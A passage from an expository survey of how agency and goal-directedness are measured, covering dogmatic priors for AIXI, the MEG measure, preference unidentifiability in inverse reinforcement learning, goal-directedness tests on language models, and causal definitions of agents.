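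How far it can change them is the subject of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing". Let ξ be a universal mixture, that is, a weighted average of all computable environments. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent keeps to the chosen policy, but pays zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior is

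ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so experience never changes their relative weights, and the weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent. If the agent departs from the policy, it gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is at most 0.0099. AIXI with this prior will therefore keep doing nothing as long as the expected reward of that policy under ξ is above 0.01.

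Leike and Hutter show that, for a fixed measure, some universal prior makes AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also show that some version of the measure gives a fixed AIXI an equally low score. For example, suppose the measure assigns a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of the measure.

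Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents that live a fixed number of steps, m. The first m bits of every program scramble the agent's actions, so all policies have the same expected reward. This machine is easy to recognize as odd because all its programs are at least m bits long. A dogmatic machine is harder to rule out. With ε at 0.01, it needs a translator of only about seven bits to run the original machine. The translator in the other direction has to include the favored policy, but that takes only a short program if the policy is "do nothing". Requiring short translators in both directions would therefore do little to exclude this case. As they point out, someone would also have to choose which machine to measure from.

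### Why prediction has an invariance theorem and action does not

The dogmatic prior ξ′ and the original prior ξ hardly differ as predictors. With ε at 0.01, ξ′ gives every record at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss is never more than ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, higher. But an agent that uses ξ′ to choose its actions can end up with almost none of the reward it could have had.

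This is because a predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted, so a hypothesis that predicts badly keeps losing weight and can cause only a limited amount of error in total. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. The environments ν and ξ differ only in what follows a departure from the policy, and the dogmatic agent never departs from it, so it can't learn which environment it is in. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what another policy would have earned.

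Leike and Hutter give an example that combines the two tasks. An agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. It keeps earning a third of the possible reward, while guessing at random would earn half. The problem disappears if the agent maximizes only the next reward, because expected later losses then don't affect its choices. Adding deliberate exploration also helps. An agent called BayesExp approaches optimal reward on average under any universal prior, but it must take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward.

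In the agent-device test, the observer predicts the triangle's moves and sees each one, so the invariance theorem applies, with a constant that depends on the languages. Legg-Hutter intelligence lacks this protection because it is a sum whose weights are never updated by observations. If two machines' weights differ by up to seven bits, a factor of 128, a score of 0.9 on one guarantees a score of only about 0.007 on the other.

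Some definitions of agency, such as that of Kenton and colleagues, depend on how a system would adapt to an intervention. Until someone carries out the intervention, these definitions resemble the case of action, because hypotheses that agree on everything the system has done can disagree completely on what it would do, and only the prior separates them. The tailored beliefs of McGregor, timorl and Virgo also rely on this difference between what a system has done and what it would do.

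### Whether natural machines agree

All these bad priors come from machines designed to cause trouble. Legg and Hutter reply that reasonable machines should give mostly similar results. They compare simple agents, including one that acts at random, one that remembers which action brought the best reward after each observation, and one that remembers two steps instead of one. The two-step agent can exploit an environment that gives reward only for alternating between two actions, but the one-step agent cannot. Legg and Hutter found that the order of such agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine, and they expect switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

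Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two policies first differ, some environment leads up to that point and then gives full reward forever for one choice and nothing for the other. The order of any two agents therefore depends on how much weight such environments have. Legg and Hutter's reply amounts to a claim that natural machines give these environments little weight.

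Müller tried to define mathematically what makes a machine natural. His rigged machine needs one bit to simulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to simulate, so he considered a random walk among universal machines, in which random input bits turn each machine into another that it can simulate. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine approached a fixed value, that value would measure the machine's naturalness without favoring any machine in advance.

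Müller proved that the walk does not settle down. In some chains of machines, each machine imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so the walk can enter such a chain and never return. The walk does settle on some restricted sets of machines, but systematically renaming the outputs gives another set that is just as good. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity, because no mathematical fact determines which string should stand for which object.

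Experiments can still test whether particular reference machines give similar results. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Legg-Hutter intelligence into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added a random-number instruction, and used each program as an environment. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and each program had 1,000 computation steps to respond to each action. An agent's score is its average reward over the sampled environments. For most agents, they used 10,000 samples per test.

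The agents were a random agent, a simple agent called Freq that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 steps, they ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, with the random agent scoring zero and MC-AIXI scoring highest. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. Episode length therefore affected the ranking even though the language stayed the same.

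Legg and Veness then varied the machine. The main test allowed 5 values in each memory cell, and they repeated it with 2, 10 and 20. They also swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the limit on computation. The results were qualitatively the same, though agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. These are all small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness call their result "one data point", and are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only language they tried.

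Their design excludes some of the worst cases by using the first bit of each program to determine whether all rewards have their sign reversed. Every environment therefore has an equally likely mirror image, which is why the random agent scores zero. By the same reasoning, any policy that ignores its rewards, including "do nothing", must score zero whatever language generates the environments. The scores of policies that respond to rewards can still change with the language.

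Vadinský repeated the test in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), once with the default settings, once with different numbers of actions and once with different numbers of observations. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents corresponded well with the originals, but those of MC-AIXI did not. The replication supports the original figures for the simpler agents but leaves open whether a very different language would rank them the same way.

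### Agreeing on a machine or learning one

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) tries to get around the problem by proposing that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Individuals could still write in their preferred languages if they added the length of an interpreter to their descriptions. This would make description lengths comparable between researchers. But if the common machine had a short command for planning, everyone would get the same low limit on the probability of "agent".

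*Realism about the external world* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a result as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. For example, after a long enough run of ones, every Solomonoff prior gives a probability close to 1 that the next symbol is another one. The required length depends on the machine, so under this standard the agent-device test would support almost no conclusions about a path of 20 moves.

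Averaging over universal machines does not avoid the choice of machine either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a prior on the machines and proves that the resulting mixture is again a Solomonoff prior on some universal machine. The modeler therefore still chooses a machine indirectly, by choosing the weights.

Sterkenburg doubts that anyone can argue for a most natural machine without arguing for particular assumptions about the data. Choosing a language for describing agents does seem to involve such assumptions. A language with a short expression for "reach the nearest" suits a world in which many systems approach things, and whether ours is such a world is a factual question. In theory, Young's mixture can use data as evidence on that question, though no computer could run the full calculation. Observing a set of records shifts the weight toward machines that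 predict them well, which amounts to learning a language from examples. A 100-bit disadvantage spread over 1,000 records is a tenth of a bit per record, provided that the records come from systems like the one under study.

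## Which goals and which kinds of rationality are allowed as explanations

A simplicity prior allows every goal but gives simpler ones more weight. Many measures instead exclude most goals by considering only a fixed class. Their results also depend on the behavior model, which specifies how competently a system is expected to pursue its goal and what kinds of mistakes it is expected to make.

### Goals that fit any behavior

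If the goal class is unrestricted, a modeler can construct a goal that fits any policy, for instance by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to anything else. A constant utility function also fits every policy, because it values every outcome equally, so every action is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning.

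A mouse that is indifferent between all outcomes has no reason to go one way rather than the other, so the constant goal predicts its moves no better than a coin toss. A measure based on prediction therefore rules out that goal automatically. The tailored goal predicts every move, so ruling it out requires a further rule. MacDermott and colleagues mention two possible rules. The modeler can define utilities over variables, such as the squares of a board, that exclude the system's own actions, or can penalize complicated utility functions. MEG restricts the variables, while Orseau and colleagues use description lengths to penalize complexity.

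### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MEG models the behavior to expect from a system that pursues a given utility function U. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, the modeler takes the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that reaches that level. This choice assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. Because the modeler does this for every reachable level, a clumsy system can also count as pursuing U.

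The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts the observed policy π, minus the accuracy of random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ sum over decisions D of ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the most random policies, n_D is the number of options at decision D, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that π produces.

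For a single decision, the most random policy at a given level of success chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the system tosses a coin, and as β grows it takes the better option more and more reliably. Consider the mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, with utilities of +1 and −1. The formula gives

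P(toward) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. Five typical runs provide five times as much, which is the 0.96 nats calculated for the log of four runs toward the cheese and one away.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score rises slowly near chance and steeply near perfection. A mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.6 scores 0.02, and one that does so with probability 0.9 scores 0.37.

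MEG is defined so that the modeler's choice of scale for the utilities does not affect it. If every utility doubles, the set of most random policies stays the same, and half the old β gives the same prediction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same when the utility function U is replaced by aU + b, as long as a is not zero.

A mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, because *a* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They add that a modeler who disagrees can put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random.

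The modeler still chooses the class of goals. When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any goal in the class receives. If the class contains all utility functions over whether the mouse gets the cheese, it effectively has three members, because the scale of the utilities doesn't matter: wanting the cheese, wanting to miss it, and not caring. Adding goals to the class can raise the score but never lower it, because the score is a maximum. In Orseau and colleagues' test, by contrast, a longer list of goals could change the result from "agent" to "device", because the goals had to share a fixed total weight.

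### Letting the measure choose the goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested the effect in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right. The other squares in the top row are a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind blows the system one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They scored each policy once for this known reward and once for a goal class containing all utility functions over squares that a small neural network can represent.

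In one experiment, the policies took the best move except for a share of random moves, the error rate.

| Error rate | MEG, known reward (nats) | MEG, neural-network goal class (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall toward zero as the errors increase, as they should. But at an error rate of 0.1, the same policy scores about eleven times as high with the wider goal class.

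MEG's behavior model probably accounts for much of this gap. It assumes that a system makes fewer errors when more is at stake, but these policies made errors as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. Suppose a system faces two choices, one worth 1 unit of utility and one worth 10, and gets each right nine times in ten. A behavior model with a constant error rate predicts this exactly and scores 0.74 nats above random choice. MEG must use a single β for both choices. The best value, about 0.26, predicts that the system gets the small choice right 57 percent of the time and the large one 93 percent, and the score drops to 0.46 nats. If the goal class also contains a utility function that makes the two choices equally important, the score returns to 0.74. With a flexible goal class, MEG can therefore make up for a mistaken behavior model by attributing a goal that the system doesn't have.

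In the other experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four, running along the top row and down the last column.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, known reward (nats) | MEG, neural-network goal class (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the known reward falls by more than half as the number of goal squares increases from one to three, then rises slightly. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to an increase in the number of policies that do well. When the goal is easy to reach, success is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The score over the goal class stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the route better than the reward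 used to compute the policy. So the highest-scoring goal is narrower than the one for which the policy is known to be optimal.

With one goal square, the score over the class is lower than the score for the known reward. This should be impossible if the class contains that reward or a close copy. The likely cause is the search method, gradient ascent on a neural network, which can stop at a local maximum and so gives only a lower bound on the true score.

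### The best-fitting goal or the average goal

Xu and Rivera don't need to search for a best goal, because their score compares how often a policy arises from random rewards with how often it arises from random choices of moves. They get this ratio from classifiers. If a classifier assigns probability p to a random reward as the source of the policy, the score is p/(1 − p).

Xu and Rivera's ratio and MEG give different results for a system that always goes to the same one of four adjacent squares. If the squares' rewards are drawn at random, that square is the best one in a quarter of the draws, and a randomly drawn policy also picks it a quarter of the time. The ratio is therefore 1, which is no evidence. MEG gives the maximum, ln 4 (1.39 nats), when all utility functions over the four squares are allowed.

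The two measures disagree partly because they use different baselines. Xu and Rivera's random policy is drawn once and then repeated, while MEG's random system chooses again at every visit. If the system goes to its square ten times out of ten, that consistency alone is evidence of a goal under MEG, but not under Xu and Rivera's definition, because a randomly drawn policy would be just as consistent.

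An average over random goals rewards whatever most goals have in common, which may have little to do with pursuing any of them. Xu and Rivera found signs of this in their taxi experiments. They changed 70 to 80 actions in trained taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the score, but the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as highly as the originals. The ratings again stayed the same when they swapped these policies' actions in pairs, changing every action except standing still. When they replaced about half of the trained policies' standing-still actions with moves, the ratings went up. The classifiers apparently responded largely to whether the taxi kept moving.

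### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

The behavior models so far have assumed that agents mostly act in ways that serve their goals. But people also err systematically, for example by overrating their own plans, and an observer might want to infer these tendencies from behavior along with the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this is impossible without further assumptions.

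Suppose we describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Suppose also that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so more data of the same kind cannot help. Every reward function is part of some compatible pair, because one can always define a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

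For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, at least five explanations are compatible.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Competent | Getting the cheese |
| Perfectly incompetent, always picks the worst option | Missing the cheese |
| Reflex that ignores rewards | None |
| Takes whatever pays most at once | 1 for each move the mouse in fact makes |
| Takes whatever pays least at once | −1 for each move the mouse in fact makes |

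Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest compatible pair does not single out the sensible one. Running any compatible pair's planner on its reward yields the policy π, so a short addition to the program for the pair produces π. Another short addition turns π into one of the last three explanations in the table. These degenerate explanations are therefore at most a few bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. In effect, they can be built from the sensible explanation. For example, "reward the mouse for whatever a competent cheese-seeker would do" is only slightly longer than "competent cheese-seeker".

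Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few bits. If it takes ten, a simplicity prior can favor one version over its opposite by at most about 1,000 to 1. The favored version may not be the sensible one, and no observation can change the odds, because both versions predict the same behavior everywhere. Watching an agent in many environments can narrow down its goal if the agent is known to be optimal, but may not if its rationality is unknown.

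The proof holds for languages in which these operations are short, and as with any simplicity prior, some artificial language will give a different answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also make the stronger conjecture that for human beings, the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because a sensible account of human bias has to contain many details. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to specify the strength of this bias for every kind of purchase. People from different cultures also explain the same behavior differently, so the choice of a sensible pair carries information about whoever makes it. This argument is persuasive for people but weaker for a mouse on a three-square board, because "right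 four times in five" may describe the mouse's behavior completely.

MEG gives the reflex explanation a score of zero, because an absent goal predicts nothing, and it excludes rewards for particular moves through the choice of variables. It gives the same score to the competent cheese-seeker and the incompetent cheese-avoider, which correspond to β and −β. This ambiguity doesn't affect MEG's answer about how strongly the mouse pursues something, but it would prevent a measure from identifying what the mouse wants. A helper acting on the mouse's behalf needs to know what the mouse wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever policy such a helper adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

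People nevertheless constantly attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behavior, for example, that someone who loses a chess game usually wanted to win. They call these normative assumptions, and every behavior model in an agency measure is one.

### Small errors in the behavior model

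No simple behavior model is exactly right, so the effect of small errors matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a mostly accurate behavior model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a largely negative answer.

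They compare the true reward with the one an observer infers, using a distance that runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A behavior model is robust to a given error if the distance stays small whatever the true reward is.

An observer who has the wrong β still infers a reward with the right ranking if the system chooses by the same exponential rule as in MEG. For example, someone who believes that cheese-seeking mice succeed nine times in ten, when the true figure is eight, still concludes that the mouse wants cheese.

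The discount rate is the factor by which a system reduces a reward's value for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual behavior models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one. They explain the result with a world of three states, A, B and C, in which the system can go from A to C directly or through B.

| | Reward X | Reward Y |
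|---|---|---|
| A to C directly | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | −90 |
| B to C | 2 | 102 |
| Value of the detour at a discount rate of 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Value of the detour at a discount rate of 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.78 |

At a discount rate of 0.90, the detour beats the direct route under both rewards, so a system with either goal takes it. At 0.89, the detour is worth taking only under reward X. Suppose the system has reward Y and discounts at 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.89. When the system takes the detour, the observer wrongly rules out Y. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how the world responds to actions.

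These theorems concern the worst case, so a single bad reward function is enough to break the guarantee. In the example, where the observer's error was 0.01, shifting a decision worth about 1 took rewards of around 100. With an error of 0.001, it would take rewards of around 800. A modeler with grounds for excluding such large, nearly canceling rewards could exclude this counterexample. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, but point out that the restricted class must still contain the true reward. They also describe a probabilistic version of their analysis, in which the guarantee needs to hold only for likely rewards.

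They also show that nearly identical policies can come from opposite goals. Suppose β = 1 and a mouse barely cares about the cheese, with utilities of +0.01 and −0.01. It goes toward the cheese with probability 0.505, and a mouse with the opposite preference does so with probability 0.495. Each run provides only about 0.0002 nats of evidence about which mouse it is, so gathering one nat takes about 5,000 runs. Requiring every reward function to be large doesn't solve the problem, since a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect how policies are ranked. MEG handles the mouse example well, because both mice score close to zero and an observer learns that there is little evidence of any goal.

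*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways researchers can try to reduce the error in the behavior model. They can add detail to the model by hand or learn it from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits the learning approach. Behavior alone does not determine the planner, so the data would have to include cases in which the observer knows the goal independently of the behavior.

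### Measuring against what the system can do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might reach the cheese only six times in ten while trying as hard as it can. MEG gives it 0.02 nats, the same score as a keen-nosed mouse that hardly bothers. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by changing the standard of comparison. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

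GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's capabilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated those capabilities.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 percent. The experimenters test its measuring ability separately by asking it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block that carefully.

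With four blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the best two make one of 17. Suppose a model builds towers of 16.2 centimeters. Compared with the optimum, it scores 1.2/2, or 0.6. If its measuring skill would allow only 16.6 centimeters, its score under the new definition is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. A second model that builds the same towers but could measure perfectly scores 0.6. (These tower heights for the models are invented, but the averages for random and best blocks follow from the range of heights.)

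The change of standard affects the results. In a task that required planning two equal towers and then building them despite disturbances, no model performed perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored close to 1, because they built about as well in the combined task as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but they did no better than the other models on the combined task, so they scored lower.

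Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step toward another goal. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its skills allowed.

The new standard also depends on the modeler's choices, since different ways of splitting the task into subtasks can give different scores. The method assumes that a model uses more of its capability on a small isolated task than on a long one. If it underuses its capability on both, its measured capability is too low and its score too high. The goal class contains only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model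 that stops measuring early might be pursuing a compromise between a tall tower and a quick reply, in which case it could be using its capabilities fully.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect more than these choices. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, this order also matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling and how many measurements they took of a single block. However, all the tasks used the same world of blocks, and Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison on hundreds of tasks in many domains.

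### Measuring against what the system believes

A system can also fail because it misperceives its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore compares the moves of GPT-OSS-20B with two optimal policies, one for the real board and one for the board as the model appears to represent it. The second board comes from a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe got about 70 percent of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but identified walls poorly.

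On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real board were right on the recovered one. If the probe reads the model's beliefs correctly, more than half of the apparent failures of goal pursuit were errors about the board. This figure needs a comparison with chance, since even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. On open boards, two of the four moves often shorten the route. The share was lowest, at 37 percent, in mazes, where usually only one move is right.

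The model did not score better overall under the new standard. On boards of 7 by 7 squares, 97 percent of its moves were optimal for the real board and 90 percent for the recovered one. On boards of 15 by 15, both figures were about 79 percent. The experimenters suspect that the model's internal map is blurred, whereas the recovered map puts the goal in a single square. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the goal, agreement rose above the figure for the real board. But more candidates also make more moves count as correct, just as a larger goal class can only raise MEG, so the increase is weak evidence that the model plans with a blurred map.

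It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. When the experimenters altered the model's internal activity to change the represented location of the goal or of the model itself, its choices changed only if they altered all layers at once. Altering a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probe had worked.

The same experiments included a test in which the assumed goal was too narrow. The experimenters put a key on the board but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. On boards with two equally short routes to the goal, it picked up a key lying on one of them 67 percent of the time. The detours toward the key are errors if reaching the goal square is the only goal considered, but many of them become predictable if the goal class includes "collect keys". The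 experimenters suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

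## Which variables go into the causal model

The experimenters who left a useless key on the board could explain the model's detours by the goal "collect keys" only because their log recorded where the key was. Whatever measure researchers use, they can't attribute a goal about something the causal model leaves out, so the choice of variables limits which goal classes they can use. In causal definitions of agency, this choice also affects which variable counts as the agent's decision and how many agents there are.

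### How the causal definition finds an agent

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. They illustrate the test on the icy three-square board, with three variables: the mouse's choice D (left or right), its position X after a possible slip, and its utility U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. D affects X, which affects U.

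Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the probability p that the mouse ends up where it meant to go. The mechanism of U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

The difference between a variable and its mechanism is easiest to see if the mouse plays many times and can learn only from earlier games. If an experimenter carries the mouse to the left in a single game, she intervenes on X, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If she makes the ice more slippery in every game, she intervenes on the mechanism of X, and she measures the mouse's decision rule only after it has finished learning.

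A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which determines its best choice.

| | Cheese on the right with probability 0.9 | Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 | 0.70, so go right | 0.30, so go left |
| Mouse goes where it meant to with probability 0.25 | 0.30, so go left | 0.70, so go right |

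Algorithm 1 finds the arrows among all six variables. For each of the 30 ordered pairs, the experimenter holds the other four variables fixed, varies the first variable in the pair and checks whether the second changes. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 reverses the mouse's rule, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 also reverses the rule, so another arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D.

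The algorithm then identifies the terminal arrows, which show what the mouse cares about for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if the mechanism of V still responds when the experimenter stops W from affecting anything downstream, but no longer responds when she stops V from affecting anything downstream.

The arrow from the mechanism of X fails the first condition, because the mouse ignores the ice if its position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from the mechanism of U meets this condition automatically, since nothing lies downstream of U. It also meets the second condition, because the mouse has no reason to change its rule if its choices don't affect where it goes. The second condition excludes variables that respond to a change through some natural process rather than to bring about an effect.

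Algorithm 2 labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. D is therefore the decision and U is the utility, while X is only a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, so this definition also needs a model of how agents behave. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by giving each decision a "rationality relation", an assumption about how the agent chooses its decision rule. This assumption determines which arrows point into the rule.

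Another assumption is that the experimenter can set the mechanisms however she likes. Suppose she can't change the ice and can lower q only from 0.9 to 0.6. Heading right still gets the cheese with probability 0.55, so the mouse never changes its rule and the algorithms find no agent. MacDermott and colleagues include this condition in their essay on agency and causal models, where they say that causal discovery can detect adaptation "given the right variables and experiments". The theorem takes the variables as given, so it guarantees that they are labelled correctly but not that they were well chosen.

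### One thermometer and three lists

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer to show how much the labels depend on the list of variables. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop uses it to build a thermometer (T), and the thermometer's readings are either correct or incorrect (C).

One modeler includes all three variables, the blueprint (B), the thermometers (T) and correctness (C). The designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. Arrows therefore run from the mechanisms of T and C to the mechanism of B. Only the arrow from C's mechanism is terminal, because the designer would not care how the workshop read blueprints if the thermometers had no effect on correctness. The blueprint is therefore the decision, and correctness is the utility.

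Another modeler leaves out the blueprint. She finds that a change of scale leads to different thermometers, so in her model the thermometer is now the decision and correctness is its utility. A third modeler keeps the blueprint but leaves out correctness. He finds that the blueprint changes with the workshop's conventions, so in his model the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility.

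| Variables | Decision | Utility | What the thermometer's mechanism describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness | How the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness | Which thermometers the workshop produces |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer | How the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers |

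The three modelers' labels look contradictory because they use "the mechanism of T" for two different quantities, only one of which responds to the scale in use. Suppose the designer always draws the scale in use and the workshop follows the blueprint 95 times in 100. When the country switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the blueprint changes, but the workshop still follows it at the same rate. In the full model, that rate is the mechanism of T. In a model without the blueprint, the mechanism of T is the share of thermometers marked in Celsius, which falls from 95 percent to 5.

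This explanation does not cover the model without correctness, where the mechanism of T is the same as in the full model. The difference there comes from the test for terminal arrows. The thermometer has nothing downstream of it in that model, so the experimenter has nothing to disconnect, and the arrow from its mechanism counts as terminal. Under this definition, a utility is something the agent still cares about when the experimenter has cut off every later effect that the model includes.

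In general, if the modeler omits a utility, its causes in the model are labeled as utilities instead, and if she omits a decision, its effects are labeled as decisions. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame. Abel and colleagues later used the same word for a larger set of choices. Each of these three lists still yields one decision and one utility, and the modelers agree about every experiment they can all describe. The designer disappears from the model only if the list has no variable that the blueprint influences and the designer cares about.

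### One agent or two

In other cases, the number of agents depends on which variables the model includes. Actor-critic training is a standard design in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S and through it the reward R. The critic produces Q, the rewards it expects from each action. Kenton and colleagues give the actor the utility Y = Q(A), the reward the critic expects from the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when its prediction is exactly right.

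Suppose that action *a* earns a reward of 1 and action *b* earns nothing. A trained critic outputs 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, and the actor chooses *a*. If an experimenter swaps the states that the actions lead to and retrains the system, the critic's outputs swap and the actor chooses *b*. But Algorithm 1 holds the critic's rule fixed when it tests for a direct arrow from the mechanism of S to the actor's rule. The actor then still chooses *a*, so there is no such arrow. The algorithms find two agents, an actor that pursues high outputs from the critic and a critic that pursues accuracy.

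If the modeler includes only the action, the state and the reward, the model has no critic to hold fixed. The actor's switch from *a* to *b* therefore counts as a direct response, and the algorithms identify a single agent that acts for the sake of reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate descriptions of the same system, though the smaller one is less detailed.

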